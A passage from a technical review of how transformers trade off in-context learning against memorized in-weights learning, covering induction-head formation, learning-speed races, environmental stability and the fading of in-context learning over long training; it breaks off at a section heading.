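Kim and colleagues suggest that the circuits for using context decay when training no longer needs them. If so, skew not only assigns each item to its better predictor but also keeps those circuits in use, because rare items need them. Bryan Chan and colleagues propose a smaller change to their own theory. They suggest that the gate cannot change abruptly between similar inputs, so items that the model answers best from its weights make it rely more on its weights for similar items too. Both explanations drop the assumption that the model chooses between context and weights independently for each input.

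Other parts of the biography experiment fit the theory better. When a prompt contradicted a memorized fact, the model came to prefer the memorized version for the most common 5% of people but followed the prompt throughout training for the rarest 5%. Without the 1% of errors, skew was not enough to produce this difference, and the model mostly followed the prompt however confident it was in the stored fact. This makes sense if copying from the prompt is then almost never wrong, since using stored facts can't be more accurate.

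The hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), is also hard to fit into the theory, because g doesn't use the context and h stores no labels.

Chen and colleagues tested separation more directly by building it into a network. They found that standard transformers with strong ICL represent the same character differently when its label in the context changes, while those with strong IWL form a tight cluster for each character that changes little with the context. They concluded that the two kinds of information compete for the same space. Their alternative network, CoQE, encodes the query image without the context and uses a separate small transformer to produce a vector for each class in the context. These vectors temporarily replace the stored vectors for those classes, and the network compares them with the encoded query.

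With about as many weights as the standard transformer, CoQE reached 89% on ICL and 81% on IWL at exponent 0, compared with 73% and 4% for the standard model. At exponent 1 it reached 90% and 82%. Skew is therefore one way to get both abilities, but a network with separate pathways can get them without it.

Besides separate pathways, the network needed random noise added to its scores during training. Without the noise, ICL fell to 55% while IWL rose to 99.6%, because the vectors computed from the context drifted toward the stored ones. The two pathways still shared a training loss, which seems to be enough for memorization to crowd out ICL.

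## How does the circuit that reads labels from context form?

A model can use in-context learning (ICL) only after training has built a circuit that performs it, and that circuit usually appears late and suddenly. A small transformer's loss may stay nearly constant for most of training before the model quickly learns to use the context. Olsson and colleagues saw a similarly sudden improvement in language models at about the time induction heads formed. The leading explanation is that the circuit has several parts, and no part lowers the loss much until the others work.

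### A slow phase before the jump

Reddy studied the jump in a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, followed by a three-layer MLP that outputs the label. The items are points in a 63-dimensional space. Each class has a random center μ, and an exemplar of that class is

x = (μ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

where η is random noise and ε sets the within-class variation. The other settings are the number of classes, the number of copies of a class in a context, the share of sequences that contain such a burst, and the Zipf exponent. The classes share 32 labels, and each context holds eight pairs.

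This network reproduced the effects of class numbers, bursts, variation and skew that Chan and colleagues had found, with one difference. If any of the training sequences lacked a burst, Reddy's network ended up with in-weights learning (IWL), whereas the larger transformer still learned from context when 10% lacked one. Reddy's result is what one would expect from the loss alone, because a network that only reads the context cannot answer the sequences without a burst. The small network learned both strategies when Reddy added sequences of entirely new classes with random labels, which it cannot answer from stored associations.

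Those new-class sequences also make ICL appear quickly, so Reddy used them to study the jump. Accuracy on new classes rises slowly at first, then jumps to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the attention patterns look almost uniform, and the network improves only by learning to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, which raises its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. At the jump, the two attention steps of an induction head appear together: each token attends to the one before it, and the query attends to the correct label.

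### Three numbers and a cliff

To find out which changes cause the jump, Reddy replaced the two attention layers with hand-built versions that have one or two adjustable numbers each. Reddy's letters differ from those used earlier for the induction head, but the numbers play the same roles, so α, β and γ keep their meanings here. In the first layer, a token gives the token before it a share of its attention equal to

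e^α / (e^α + the number of other tokens it can see)

In the second layer, the query's attention to position j is proportional to

exp(β mⱼ + κ dⱼ)

Here mⱼ measures how well the query matches what position j retrieved in the first layer, and dⱼ is 1 for labels and 0 for items. A large κ would make the query attend to labels in general. Reddy fixed κ at zero and the jump still occurred, so a general preference for labels does not trigger it. With only α, β and a trained classifier, the model still showed all the effects of the training data.

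Reddy then simplified the classifier too, which gives a formula for the loss. Suppose there are N pairs in the context, L possible labels and one copy of the query's class. The correct label's attention score is y, and the other 2N tokens have a score of zero:

y = β e^α / (e^α + N)

The number γ measures how much more strongly the output layer responds to a label's own vector than to the vector of another label. The correct label then beats each wrong label in the context by a margin z, and each label outside the context by a margin z′:

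z = γ (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = γ e^y / (e^y + 2N)

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

Each number sits inside the next one's exponential, which is why the loss has a steep drop that Reddy calls a cliff. With eight pairs and 32 labels, removing any one part from a working circuit undoes most of the gain:

| α | β | γ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.11 |
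| 5 | 0 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 3.47 |

The last value is the loss from guessing uniformly among 32 labels. Guessing uniformly among the eight labels in the context gives a loss of 2.08, so a circuit that lacks only the first layer does no better than the simple strategy of the slow phase.

Training starts with all three numbers at zero. The gradients for α and β are then exactly zero, because attention makes no difference while the output layer ignores what attention retrieves. Only γ has a gradient:

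−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

With 32 labels and eight pairs this is −0.044. Training therefore raises γ first, because a larger γ helps the network rule out labels that are not in the context. Close to the start, the gradient for β is proportional to γ, and the gradient for α is proportional to βγ. Growth in γ therefore speeds up β, and growth in both speeds up α, until the loss eventually drops sharply.

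If every possible label is in the context, L equals N and even the gradient for γ vanishes. Guessing among the labels in the context is then no better than guessing among all labels, so the slow phase brings no improvement. Reddy tested this with eight labels and eight pairs. Only two of six runs learned from context, and the other four settled slowly into a worse solution. Learning to guess among the labels in the context first seems to help the network learn the harder strategy of finding the right one.

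Language models may not need this stage. Many use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score outputs, and Reddy points out that this could align the two from the beginning, which amounts to starting with a large γ.

### Holding parts of the circuit in place

Reddy's measurements on the full network show which patterns appear together, but they cannot show which parts delay the others. In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested this directly by clamping, which means fixing some of a network's internal activations at chosen values throughout training. For example, they forced a first-layer head to attend perfectly to the previous token from the first step, then measured how fast the network learned everything else. They borrowed the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch neurons on and off.

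They used their meta-training task, with two pairs in the context and five labels. The loss stalled at 0.69, where the network gave equal probability to the two labels in the context, and then dropped until accuracy reached 99.99%. This is the same slow phase that Reddy found, with accuracy rising from 20% to 50% before the jump.

A toy model explains what clamping should reveal. Singh and colleagues trained three vectors whose product has to match a target. With single numbers a, b and c instead of vectors and a target of 1, the loss is

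½(1 − abc)²

and gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, each changes at a rate of only about 0.01. The loss takes about 8 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, then only another 1.4 units to fall to 0.04. If b and c are already 1, a changes at the rate 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly from the start, halving every 0.35 units. A plateau is therefore a sign that at least two parts are still waiting for each other, and a smooth exponential fall suggests that only one part is left to learn.

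The team applied this test to a network with a single second-layer head:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer attention pattern | Everything else | Almost the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
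| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential fall |

They concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's attention to the previous token, which it carries forward; the matching of the query to the retrieved items; and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The three parts match α, β and γ well, except in the first layer. Clamping only that layer's attention pattern barely helped, while clamping its attention and output together helped a lot. Reddy's simplified model hard-wires this output, so α probably captures only part of what the first layer has to learn.

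Clamping also separated the effects of two data properties, the number of classes and the number of labels. Singh and colleagues found that increasing either one delayed the jump. Of the matching and copying steps, more classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. Chan and colleagues had found that more classes favor ICL, which is compatible with the delay if additional classes slow memorization even more than they slow the induction head.

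### Why longer contexts delay the jump

The order in which the parts form also determines how long the whole circuit takes to form. Muşat and colleagues (2025) proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, γ always forms first, then β, then α, so the circuit forms from the output backward. They count a number as formed when it first exceeds 1/2. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that all items and labels have perpendicular vectors, and that the query always matches the last pair.

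Untrained attention gives the query an average of everything in the context. With N pairs, the correct label makes up roughly a 1/(2N) share of that average, so the gradient for γ is proportional to 1/N and γ takes time proportional to N to form. Once γ is in place, β can benefit from what the first layer retrieves. The untrained first layer gives each label an average of the earlier tokens, which contains a faint trace of the item before it. That trace also shrinks as 1/N, so the gradient for β is proportional to 1/N² and β takes time proportional to N². α then forms quickly because, with the rest of the circuit in place, better attention in the first layer now reduces the loss.

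The time until ICL emerges is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs should make it four times as long, and their simulations match this prediction. When only these three numbers could learn and 16 others stayed at zero, the jump came slightly sooner, so the induction head can form without help from any other part of the network.

A separate experiment comes close to the same law. Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, study how attention comes to focus on a few relevant tokens, which both layers of an induction head need to do. They trained transformers to look up a token's partner in the context, without repeated pairs, and fitted the length of the plateau with

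T = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

The fit explains 98% of the variation. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau 4.8 times as long, slightly more than the theory predicts. Doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long. The theory doesn't include this effect because its items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence. The vocabulary effect is consistent with the clamping results, in which more classes slowed matching and more labels slowed copying.

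Zucchet and colleagues found that sparse attention emerges sooner in single-layer transformers when tokens repeat within a context, a property called burstiness. This is probably because untrained attention spreads evenly over the context, so several copies of the relevant token together get more attention than a single copy would and give the network a stronger signal to learn from.

### Four directions in the weights

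The analyses so far leave out memorization, but Musat and colleagues (2026) analyze the circuit that memorizes together with the one that reads labels from context. If tokens are interchangeable, so that swapping two of them throughout the dataset along with their usual partners changes nothing, then the average gradient treats them alike, and gradient descent can only change the weights in ways that do the same. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs, this leaves 28 possible directions of change, regardless of the number of weights. They prove that networks starting within this set of directions stay there, but show only experimentally that randomly initialized networks move toward it.

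Only four of the 28 directions grew much in training. Three are the α, β and γ of the induction head. The fourth, δ, sends the query directly to its usual partner. With only these four, the model's scores for the possible answers are

z = γ Σⱼ Aⱼ e(xⱼ) + δ c(q), where Aⱼ = exp(β aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β aₖ)

Here e(xⱼ) is the vector of the token at position j, and aⱼ is the share of first-layer attention from that position to a copy of the query token. A large α makes this share close to 1 for a label that follows the query token. The vector c(q) corresponds to the query's usual partner and is zero for a rare query token, which has no usual partner. The first term of z is the induction head, and the second is a lookup table.

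The data again enter through f_r (the share of rare tokens), f_v (the share of exceptions to the usual partners) and b (the number of copies of the relevant pair). Musat and colleagues call f_v within-class variability, but it is closer to the changing labels that Chan and colleagues tested than to different drawings of one character.

The initial gradient for δ is proportional to (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v), the share of queries that a lookup table can answer. It doesn't depend on b, because the lookup table ignores the context. δ can also grow before any other part has formed, while the induction head depends on three numbers that multiply or amplify one another.

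Once δ is large, there are three kinds of query:

- If the query is a common token with its usual partner, the lookup table already gives the right answer. The loss is close to zero, so the induction head gets almost no gradient.
- If the query is a rare token, δ has no effect on the scores, so the gradient is unchanged.
- If the query is a common token with an unusual partner, the lookup table adds to the score of a wrong answer. This barely changes the gradient for the induction head as long as the vocabulary is large.

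The last two shares add up to the shrinking factor from earlier, f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v, and burstiness multiplies the gradient by b. The table compares a few kinds of data. The δ column is relative to data with only common tokens and no exceptions, and the last column is relative to data with only rare tokens and one copy of each pair.

| Rare tokens (f_r) | Exceptions (f_v) | Copies (b) | Initial gradient for δ | Gradient for the head once δ is large |
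|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 10% | 3 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

If the gradient is smaller by a constant factor, training follows the same path more slowly. The induction head in the third row should therefore take about 3.6 times as long to form as it would with only rare tokens. With three copies of the relevant pair, the delay almost disappears, provided the context is long enough for the factor b to hold.

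The shrinking factor is approximate, with an error of order Ve^(−δ) + 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 80 tokens, the first term is small only when δ is well above ln 80, or about 4.4. There is a further error when the query's usual partner appears elsewhere in the context by chance.

### How well does the four-direction theory match experiments?

Musat and colleagues trained the two-layer transformer on 16 common and 64 rare tokens, with four pairs in the context and rare tokens 90% of the time. δ grew first and leveled off before the other three had moved much, even though the lookup table could answer only a tenth of the queries. When they reset every other direction to zero after each training step, the model learned in nearly the same way. They then removed parts of the trained model:

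| Directions kept | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 77% | 22% |
| α, β, γ and δ | 76% | 14% |
| α, β and γ | 75% | 10% |
| δ only | 1% | 99% |
| Any two of α, β and γ | 0–5% | 0–6% |

The induction head again needs all three of its parts. More surprisingly, the intact model scored only 22% on the IWL test, even though its weights held nearly all the associations (δ alone scored 99%). The context in that test doesn't contain the right pair, and the induction head apparently copies something wrong and overrides the lookup table. So a model can score low on IWL even when its weights store nearly all the associations, at least in a network this small.

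The experiment supports the four directions better than it supports the predicted delays. It is a single run of 250 steps, with no exceptions and no repeated pairs. With 90% rare tokens, the formula predicts that stored associations weaken the induction head's gradient by only 10%, which would be hard to see. The run also doesn't settle whether memorization usually comes first, because its sixteen common tokens form only eight associations. The Omniglot task has 1,600 or more, and each gets a much smaller share of the training signal. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* treats the two circuits as largely independent, in which case the outcome depends mostly on how fast each one forms.

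### Several induction heads at once

A transformer with more than two layers can build the same circuit in several places. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on rare tokens only, so that memorizing was useless. An induction head could form in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Across several thousand runs, they varied the starting strength of the matching part of two of these heads, the one in layers 1 and 2 and the one in layers 2 and 3.

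The simplest prediction is that a head wins if its own parts start out strong. This roughly held for the head in layers 2 and 3, but the head in layers 1 and 2 won only when its rival's matching part also started out strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that the two heads that use layer 1 help each other because they share their first part, while both compete with the head in layers 2 and 3. A strong start for that head may suppress the head in layers 1 and 3, which lets the head in layers 1 and 2 win.

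Heads within one layer also affect each other. Singh and colleagues trained their network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head switched on and the other seven off. Every head learned the task alone, at different speeds, and the fastest one also became the strongest when all eight trained together. The order of the others changed. The third slowest head alone was the second to form in the full network, perhaps because the first head had already made it easier to learn. The full network also made the jump sooner than any head did alone.

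## What decides which solution training finds first?

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy found that a small network developed in-context learning (ICL) once memorizing the labels took longer than building the circuit that reads them from the context. The network had room to store every label, so a lack of storage did not explain the change.

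### Two circuits that share one loss

Nguyen and Reddy created K items, each a random vector with 63 components, and gave each item a fixed label of +1 or −1. A training sequence holds 100 random item-label pairs from this pool, followed by a query that copies one of the 100 items, so a model can answer perfectly with either ICL or in-weights learning (IWL). Because each item shares a token with its label, the network doesn't need a previous-token head, and one attention layer followed by an MLP is enough.

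With far fewer than 10,000 pairs in the pool, the network memorized the labels and never learned to use the context. With far more, it reliably learned in-context learning and showed no in-weights learning. Near 10,000, some runs ended with in-context learning and others with in-weights learning, and very few fell in between.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model with two independent parts. The MLP sees only the query and outputs a logit. The attention head sees the context and outputs a second logit:

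z = w Σⱼ Aⱼ ℓⱼ, where Aⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·q) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ·q)

Here xⱼ and ℓⱼ are the j-th item and its label, and q is the query. β sets how sharply the head attends to a match, as in an induction head, and w sets how strongly the retrieved label affects the answer, much like γ. The model adds the two logits to get its prediction. The parts share no weights, so they affect each other only through the loss. When one part already answers a query confidently, the other gets almost no gradient from that query.

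### How long each circuit takes

Early in training, w and β are small. For a context of N pairs, with N large and K much larger, the loss is then approximately

loss ≈ (loss of the MLP alone) − (c/N)(e^β w − c₂w²/2)

where c is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls toward zero as the MLP memorizes. The number c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends only on the MLP. Because the second term is divided by N, the head barely affects the MLP at this stage. The MLP does affect the head, because c multiplies both of the head's learning rates:

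dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β

If w starts at zero, β can't change until w has grown. Muşat and colleagues found the same order, with copying forming before matching. Once w has grown, e^β speeds up the growth of both w and β, and the head forms suddenly.

The time this takes follows in a few steps. While w is small, the c₂w term is negligible, and dividing the first equation by the second gives w dw = dβ. If β starts at β₀ and w at zero, then w = √(2(β − β₀)). Substituting this into the second equation and integrating from β₀ to infinity gives the moment t at which ICL appears:

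2 ∫₀ᵗ c dt′ = √(2π) N e^(−β₀)

The left side grows at the same rate as training time while the MLP is guessing, because 2c is then 1, and it grows more slowly as the MLP memorizes. ICL appears when the left side reaches the value on the right, which is about 250 for N = 100 and β₀ = 0, in units proportional to training steps. If the MLP finishes memorizing before then, the left side stops growing and ICL never appears.

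The clock's final reading therefore measures how long memorization takes. Nguyen and Reddy had no theory for how it depends on K, so they trained MLPs alone on 500 to 50,000 pairs and found that it grows as K^0.7. Doubling the number of pairs makes memorization take about 1.6 times as long, while the head's own formation time stays the same. The two times are equal at a threshold K*:

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) e^(−β₀/0.7)

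Doubling the context length should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The threshold also depends on the random starting value of β. It is a third higher for a network that starts at −0.1 than for one that starts at 0.1, so with the same data one may memorize while the other learns from context.

Capacity cannot explain the threshold here, because the MLP alone can memorize 10,000 pairs almost perfectly. Nguyen and Reddy allow that it may matter in other networks, because if an MLP could never memorize everything, c would stay above zero, the clock would keep running, and ICL would always appear eventually. They expect the same when item frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, because rare pairs then keep the loss up. Musat and colleagues' shrinking factor is consistent with this. After memorization, the clock runs at a speed equal to the share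 of queries that the network cannot answer from stored associations.

### Does the race occur in real transformers?

Nguyen and Reddy checked six predictions of the simple model on the full one-layer transformer.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The threshold K* grows as N^1.43 | It grew as N^1.41 |
| The time until ICL appears is proportional to N | The median time was |
| A few random starts take far longer than the rest | They did, in over 100 runs per context length |
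| Near the threshold, ICL appears early or never | With 9,666 pairs, the runs split into these two groups |
| ICL often fails if every context holds equal numbers of both labels | Far fewer runs learned it, and the threshold rose greatly |
| After ICL appears, IWL loss ≈ −½ ln(ICL loss) | The two losses followed this curve closely |

The most surprising prediction is that training can go wrong when the context contains equal numbers of each label. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the query's label is +1 with probability 55%, so following the majority is slightly better than guessing. This gives w an early push before the head can match anything. With exactly 50 labels of each kind, there is no such push, and both β and w can fall below zero. The head then avoids the matching item and reverses the labels it reads. This is slightly better than guessing, because 50 of the other 99 labels are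 the opposite of the right one, but it doesn't lead to a head that finds the matching item. Reddy's earlier network failed in a similar way when every possible label was in the context.

The last prediction tests whether the two parts are independent. When the context has no match for the query, a trained head still attends to some item, and that item's label is wrong half the time. A confident wrong answer has a loss of about w, so the IWL loss is about w/2, while the ICL loss is about e^(−w). At w = 5, the ICL loss is 0.007 and the IWL loss is 2.5, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A strong induction head can therefore badly hurt the IWL score, as it apparently did in Musat and colleagues' transformer. Once the head works, memorization also slows to about e^(−w) times its earlier rate. In this model, ICL later fades only if weight decay pushes w back down.

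The dependence on N is linear here, but the delay grew as N² or slightly faster in the experiments where items and labels were separate tokens and two layers therefore had to learn selective attention. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that each such layer adds to the exponent, which would explain an exponent of 1 for a task that needs only one such layer. On a regression task, they also found that the optimizer and the architecture change such exponents, so 1.43 is unlikely to be universal.

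Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, ran a more direct test by changing the speed of one circuit at a time in a two-layer transformer that predicted sequences from a pool of random processes. Slowing the circuit that reads the context roughly doubled the number of processes needed before the network stopped memorizing, and speeding up memorization by feeding in the identity of the process increased that number about tenfold. Because the networks were otherwise the same, this is the strongest evidence that speed decides the outcome.

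Architectures also differ in how quickly they learn ICL. Kapl and colleagues trained their four types of model on Omniglot sequences with shuffled labels, a task that only ICL can solve. The looped, grown and four-layer models learned it sooner than the standard 12-layer transformer, though all four came close to 100% accuracy by one million steps. Learning ICL sooner may also explain why the looped and grown models kept more of it when labels were permanent.

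### When rules change and examples mislead

In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, labels never change and the examples in context are always correct. *Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) relaxed both conditions. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. A water flea grows a protective helmet only when it detects chemicals from predators, which makes sense if predators come and go and the chemicals reliably indicate them. If predators were always present, the flea could be born with a helmet. By analogy, ICL should do well when rules change often and examples are trustworthy, and IWL when rules stay the same.

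They called the two variables environmental stability and cue reliability, and varied them in two tasks. All sequences in a training batch follow the same rule, which may change from one batch to the next.

In sinusoid regression, the rule is a wave, A sin(x + φ). The context gives ten points on the wave, and the model must predict the height at an eleventh. Random noise in the heights makes the examples less reliable. After each batch, the amplitude A and the phase φ change according to

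new value = s × old value + (1 − s) × fresh random value

where s is the stability. At s = 0 every batch has a completely new wave, and at s = 1 the wave never changes.

In the Omniglot task, the rule assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each of 1,623 characters. The context has two character-label pairs, one of which contains the query's character, and each label in the context is correct with a probability between 50% and 100%. After each batch, every character keeps its label with probability (1 + s)/2. At s = 0 the labels are random in each batch, and at s = 1 they never change.

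Ku and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer for 50,000 steps of 128 sequences each. They tried 132 combinations of stability and reliability in each task and nine vocabulary sizes in Omniglot, with three random seeds per setting, for 819 runs in total.

To find out which strategy a model prefers, they give it a clean, noiseless prompt that follows a new rule. They then measure its error against two answers, the one that the prompt implies (E_ICL) and the one that the current training rule implies (E_IWL). The preference score is

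S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. A model that always follows the prompt scores close to 1, and one that always follows its training scores close to 0. As with the flip test, a score near 0.5 is ambiguous.

### Which strategy is ahead at the end?

The scores at the end of training mostly fit the biological analogy:

| Stability | Sinusoid regression | Omniglot |
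|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | More ICL with cleaner examples | Reliability of the labels decides |
| About 0.95 | ICL in steep decline | Reliability still decides |
| 1 | IWL, however clean the examples | IWL, except with perfectly reliable labels |

Stable environments favor IWL. One heading in the paper has this backward, but the text under it and the conference slides, *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, are correct. The paper's verbal explanation of the score contains a similar mistake, describing a larger error against the prompt's answer as a preference for ICL.

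The sharp change in Omniglot makes sense because each character is the query only about once in 13 batches. At s = 0.9, a character's label lasts 20 batches on average, so the model sees the character as the query only once or twice before the label changes. At s = 0.999, a label lasts 2,000 batches, or about 160 queries, and storing it in the weights becomes worthwhile.

The sinusoid results are harder to interpret because the update rule also pulls the wave's amplitude and phase toward the average of their ranges. At s = 0.8, they vary only a third as much as at s = 0. Higher stability therefore reduces the variety of waves as well as slowing their change, until at s = 1 there is just one. The test waves come from the full range, so a low score at high stability may partly reflect training on a narrower range of waves.

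On Omniglot, models trained with perfectly reliable labels could keep a strong preference for ICL even when the rules never changed. This exception fits the analogy with biology poorly, because biologists usually assume that flexibility takes resources to maintain. Both strategies always give the right answer in this setting, and Ku and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on which is easier to learn.

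### Opposite orders

The two tasks also differ in which strategy comes first. In Omniglot with permanent labels, the preference for ICL starts high and declines during training, at a rate that depends on cue reliability. In sinusoid regression at s = 0.8, IWL is the temporary strategy. The preference for ICL starts lower and gradually rises, especially when the examples are clean.

Ku and colleagues attribute the order in which training finds the two solutions to their difficulty. In Omniglot, IWL requires memorizing 1,623 labels, while ICL only requires finding the matching character in a context of two pairs. In sinusoid regression, IWL requires fitting a single curve, which neural networks do quickly, while ICL requires a circuit that performs regression on ten points. The narrow range of waves at s = 0.8 makes IWL easier still, since one average wave already fits them all fairly well.

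The kinetic model can explain why ICL appears later in the sinusoid task rather than not at all. Its equations imply that ICL eventually appears whenever the stored solution leaves some loss, and a stored wave always leaves some because the wave keeps changing.

### Measuring the cost of learning

To put a number on difficulty, Ku and colleagues used the prequential codelength, which is the total loss a learner accumulates when it predicts each answer before learning from it:

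L = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | xₜ; θₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ and yₜ are the t-th input and answer, and θₜ₋₁ are the weights after training on everything before them. The name comes from data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the answers one at a time, and both retrain as they go. An answer the current model expects takes few bits to send, so a task the model learns quickly has a short code. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this method to compress the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size.

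Ku and colleagues measured each strategy in an environment that strongly favors it. For ICL, the rules were new in every batch and the examples were perfectly reliable. For IWL, the rules were permanent and the examples were very noisy or, in Omniglot, no better than chance. They then summed the training loss over all 50,000 steps. The total was much lower for ICL in Omniglot and for IWL in sinusoid regression. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower total loss appeared first in training.

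The sum depends on both the speed of learning and the final loss. Over 50,000 steps, a strategy that stays at a loss of 0.69 for 10,000 steps and then drops to zero has a sum of 6,900. One that drops immediately to 0.2 and stays there has a sum of 10,000, although it learned faster. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) separates the two by counting only the area between the loss curve and its final level, which is an estimate of the information in the trained model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this reading some theoretical support by proving that a related quantity, the prequential regret, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. Ku and colleagues use the whole sum. In the regression task, they also add up squared errors instead of log losses, so their sums are comparable within a task but not between tasks.

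The order in which training finds the solutions matches their codelengths, but this doesn't show that codelength causes the order. To test that, Ku and colleagues shortened the codelength of IWL in Omniglot by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to as few as 100. They kept stability at 0.999 and the labels in the context 95% reliable. Seeing every character at least once takes about 12,900 random draws on average with 1,623 characters, but only about 520 with 100.

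With all 1,623 characters, the model relied mainly on ICL from early in training onward. With 100, its score began below 0.2, meaning it relied almost entirely on its weights, and it switched to ICL later. Making one strategy easier was therefore enough to change which came first. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that fewer classes favor IWL, and with Nguyen and Reddy's threshold.

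The later switch to ICL is less well explained. In this experiment, the context is wrong 5% of the time. Stored labels would do equally well if the model could relearn a changed label within about 100 batches, during which each of the 100 characters is the query about 128 times. Ku and colleagues consider ICL the better strategy in the long run, but their learning rate also shrinks over training, which slows relearning and may itself push the model toward the context.

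### Are 50,000 steps enough?

The shrinking learning rate also makes it hard to tell whether a strategy is final, since a curve that flattens near the end may only mean that the weights have almost stopped changing. The runs by Ku and colleagues are also short. In the original Omniglot set-up, ICL had not yet peaked after 500,000 steps, and Singh and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained much longer. Ku and colleagues use larger batches, so the gap in data is smaller, with 6.4 million sequences against 16 million in those 500,000 steps. But the models that kept ICL with permanent rules and perfectly reliable labels might well have lost it with more training.

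## Does in-context learning disappear if training goes on?

In-context learning (ICL) often disappears if training continues. Singh and colleagues showed this in 2023 by repeating a 2022 Omniglot experiment by Stephanie Chan's team and training up to a hundred times longer. The original runs had stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL had peaked. In runs of up to 50 million steps, ICL rose, peaked and then slowly faded, although the training loss kept falling. Researchers usually call this rise and fall transience.

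### Losing an ability that still works

Singh and colleagues chose settings that had strongly favored ICL in 2022: a 12-layer transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings, 1,600 classes of 20 drawings each, and only bursty sequences. As the ICL test score fell from its peak, the in-weights learning (IWL) test score rose slowly. Training accuracy was 100%, so neither the accuracy nor the loss showed the change.

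Chan's team had already seen ICL fade in some runs, but only when the context in some training sequences did not include the query's class, which rewards memorizing labels. Singh and colleagues found that models also lost ICL when the context always held three drawings of the query's class with the right label, even though ICL alone could solve every training sequence.

They suggested that in-context learning might disappear because of the last small part of the loss. Softmax attention always gives some weight to items that don't match, so a model that copies from the context can never put all its probability on one answer. A model that uses a stored association doesn't have this problem. They left this idea for later work to test.

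The finding also matters for how developers train language models. They often train small models on far more data than is efficient for reaching a given loss, because small models are cheaper to run afterward. In doing so, they assume that an ability, once it has appeared, will last as long as the loss keeps improving. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice ICL fading.

### What changes the rise and the fall

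Singh and colleagues then varied the model and the data, with two runs per setting:

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend (18 layers peaked lower than 12) | About the same |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per class (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Faster |
| More classes (12,800 instead of 1,600) | Higher | Slower |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slow |
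| Zipf exponent 2 | No ICL | None to measure |
| Word vectors instead of drawings | Lower and earlier | Sooner |

Adding drawings per class and adding classes both enlarge the dataset, but they have opposite effects on how fast ICL declines. To compare them fairly, Singh and colleagues built two datasets of 256,000 image-label pairs each, one with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly with more classes. It did worse with 160 drawings per class than with 20, so within-class variation helps only up to a point.

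Their tentative explanation is that each class appears less often when there are more classes. In 50 million steps of 32 sequences, each of 1,600 classes is the query about a million times, while each of 12,800 classes is the query about 125,000 times. Changing the number of drawings per class doesn't change these counts, so the weights have just as many chances to learn each label. As in the 2022 experiment, the additional classes are rotated and mirrored characters, some of which have several labels, so the comparison is not entirely clean.

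With a Zipf exponent of 1, the model combined ICL with much better IWL, as it had in 2022, but only temporarily. Its ICL peaked very late and then began to decline. Singh and colleagues inferred that ICL would disappear completely with even longer training, but their runs were too short to show this. The late decline fits the theory that skew delays the loss of ICL because rare classes take longer to memorize.

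Some of the slow declines may have another cause, the learning rate. In these experiments it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so at 50 million steps it is a tenth of what it was at 500,000. If ICL peaks later, the weights change more slowly during its decline, so the decline could be gentler even if the data did nothing to protect ICL.

### From drawings to word vectors

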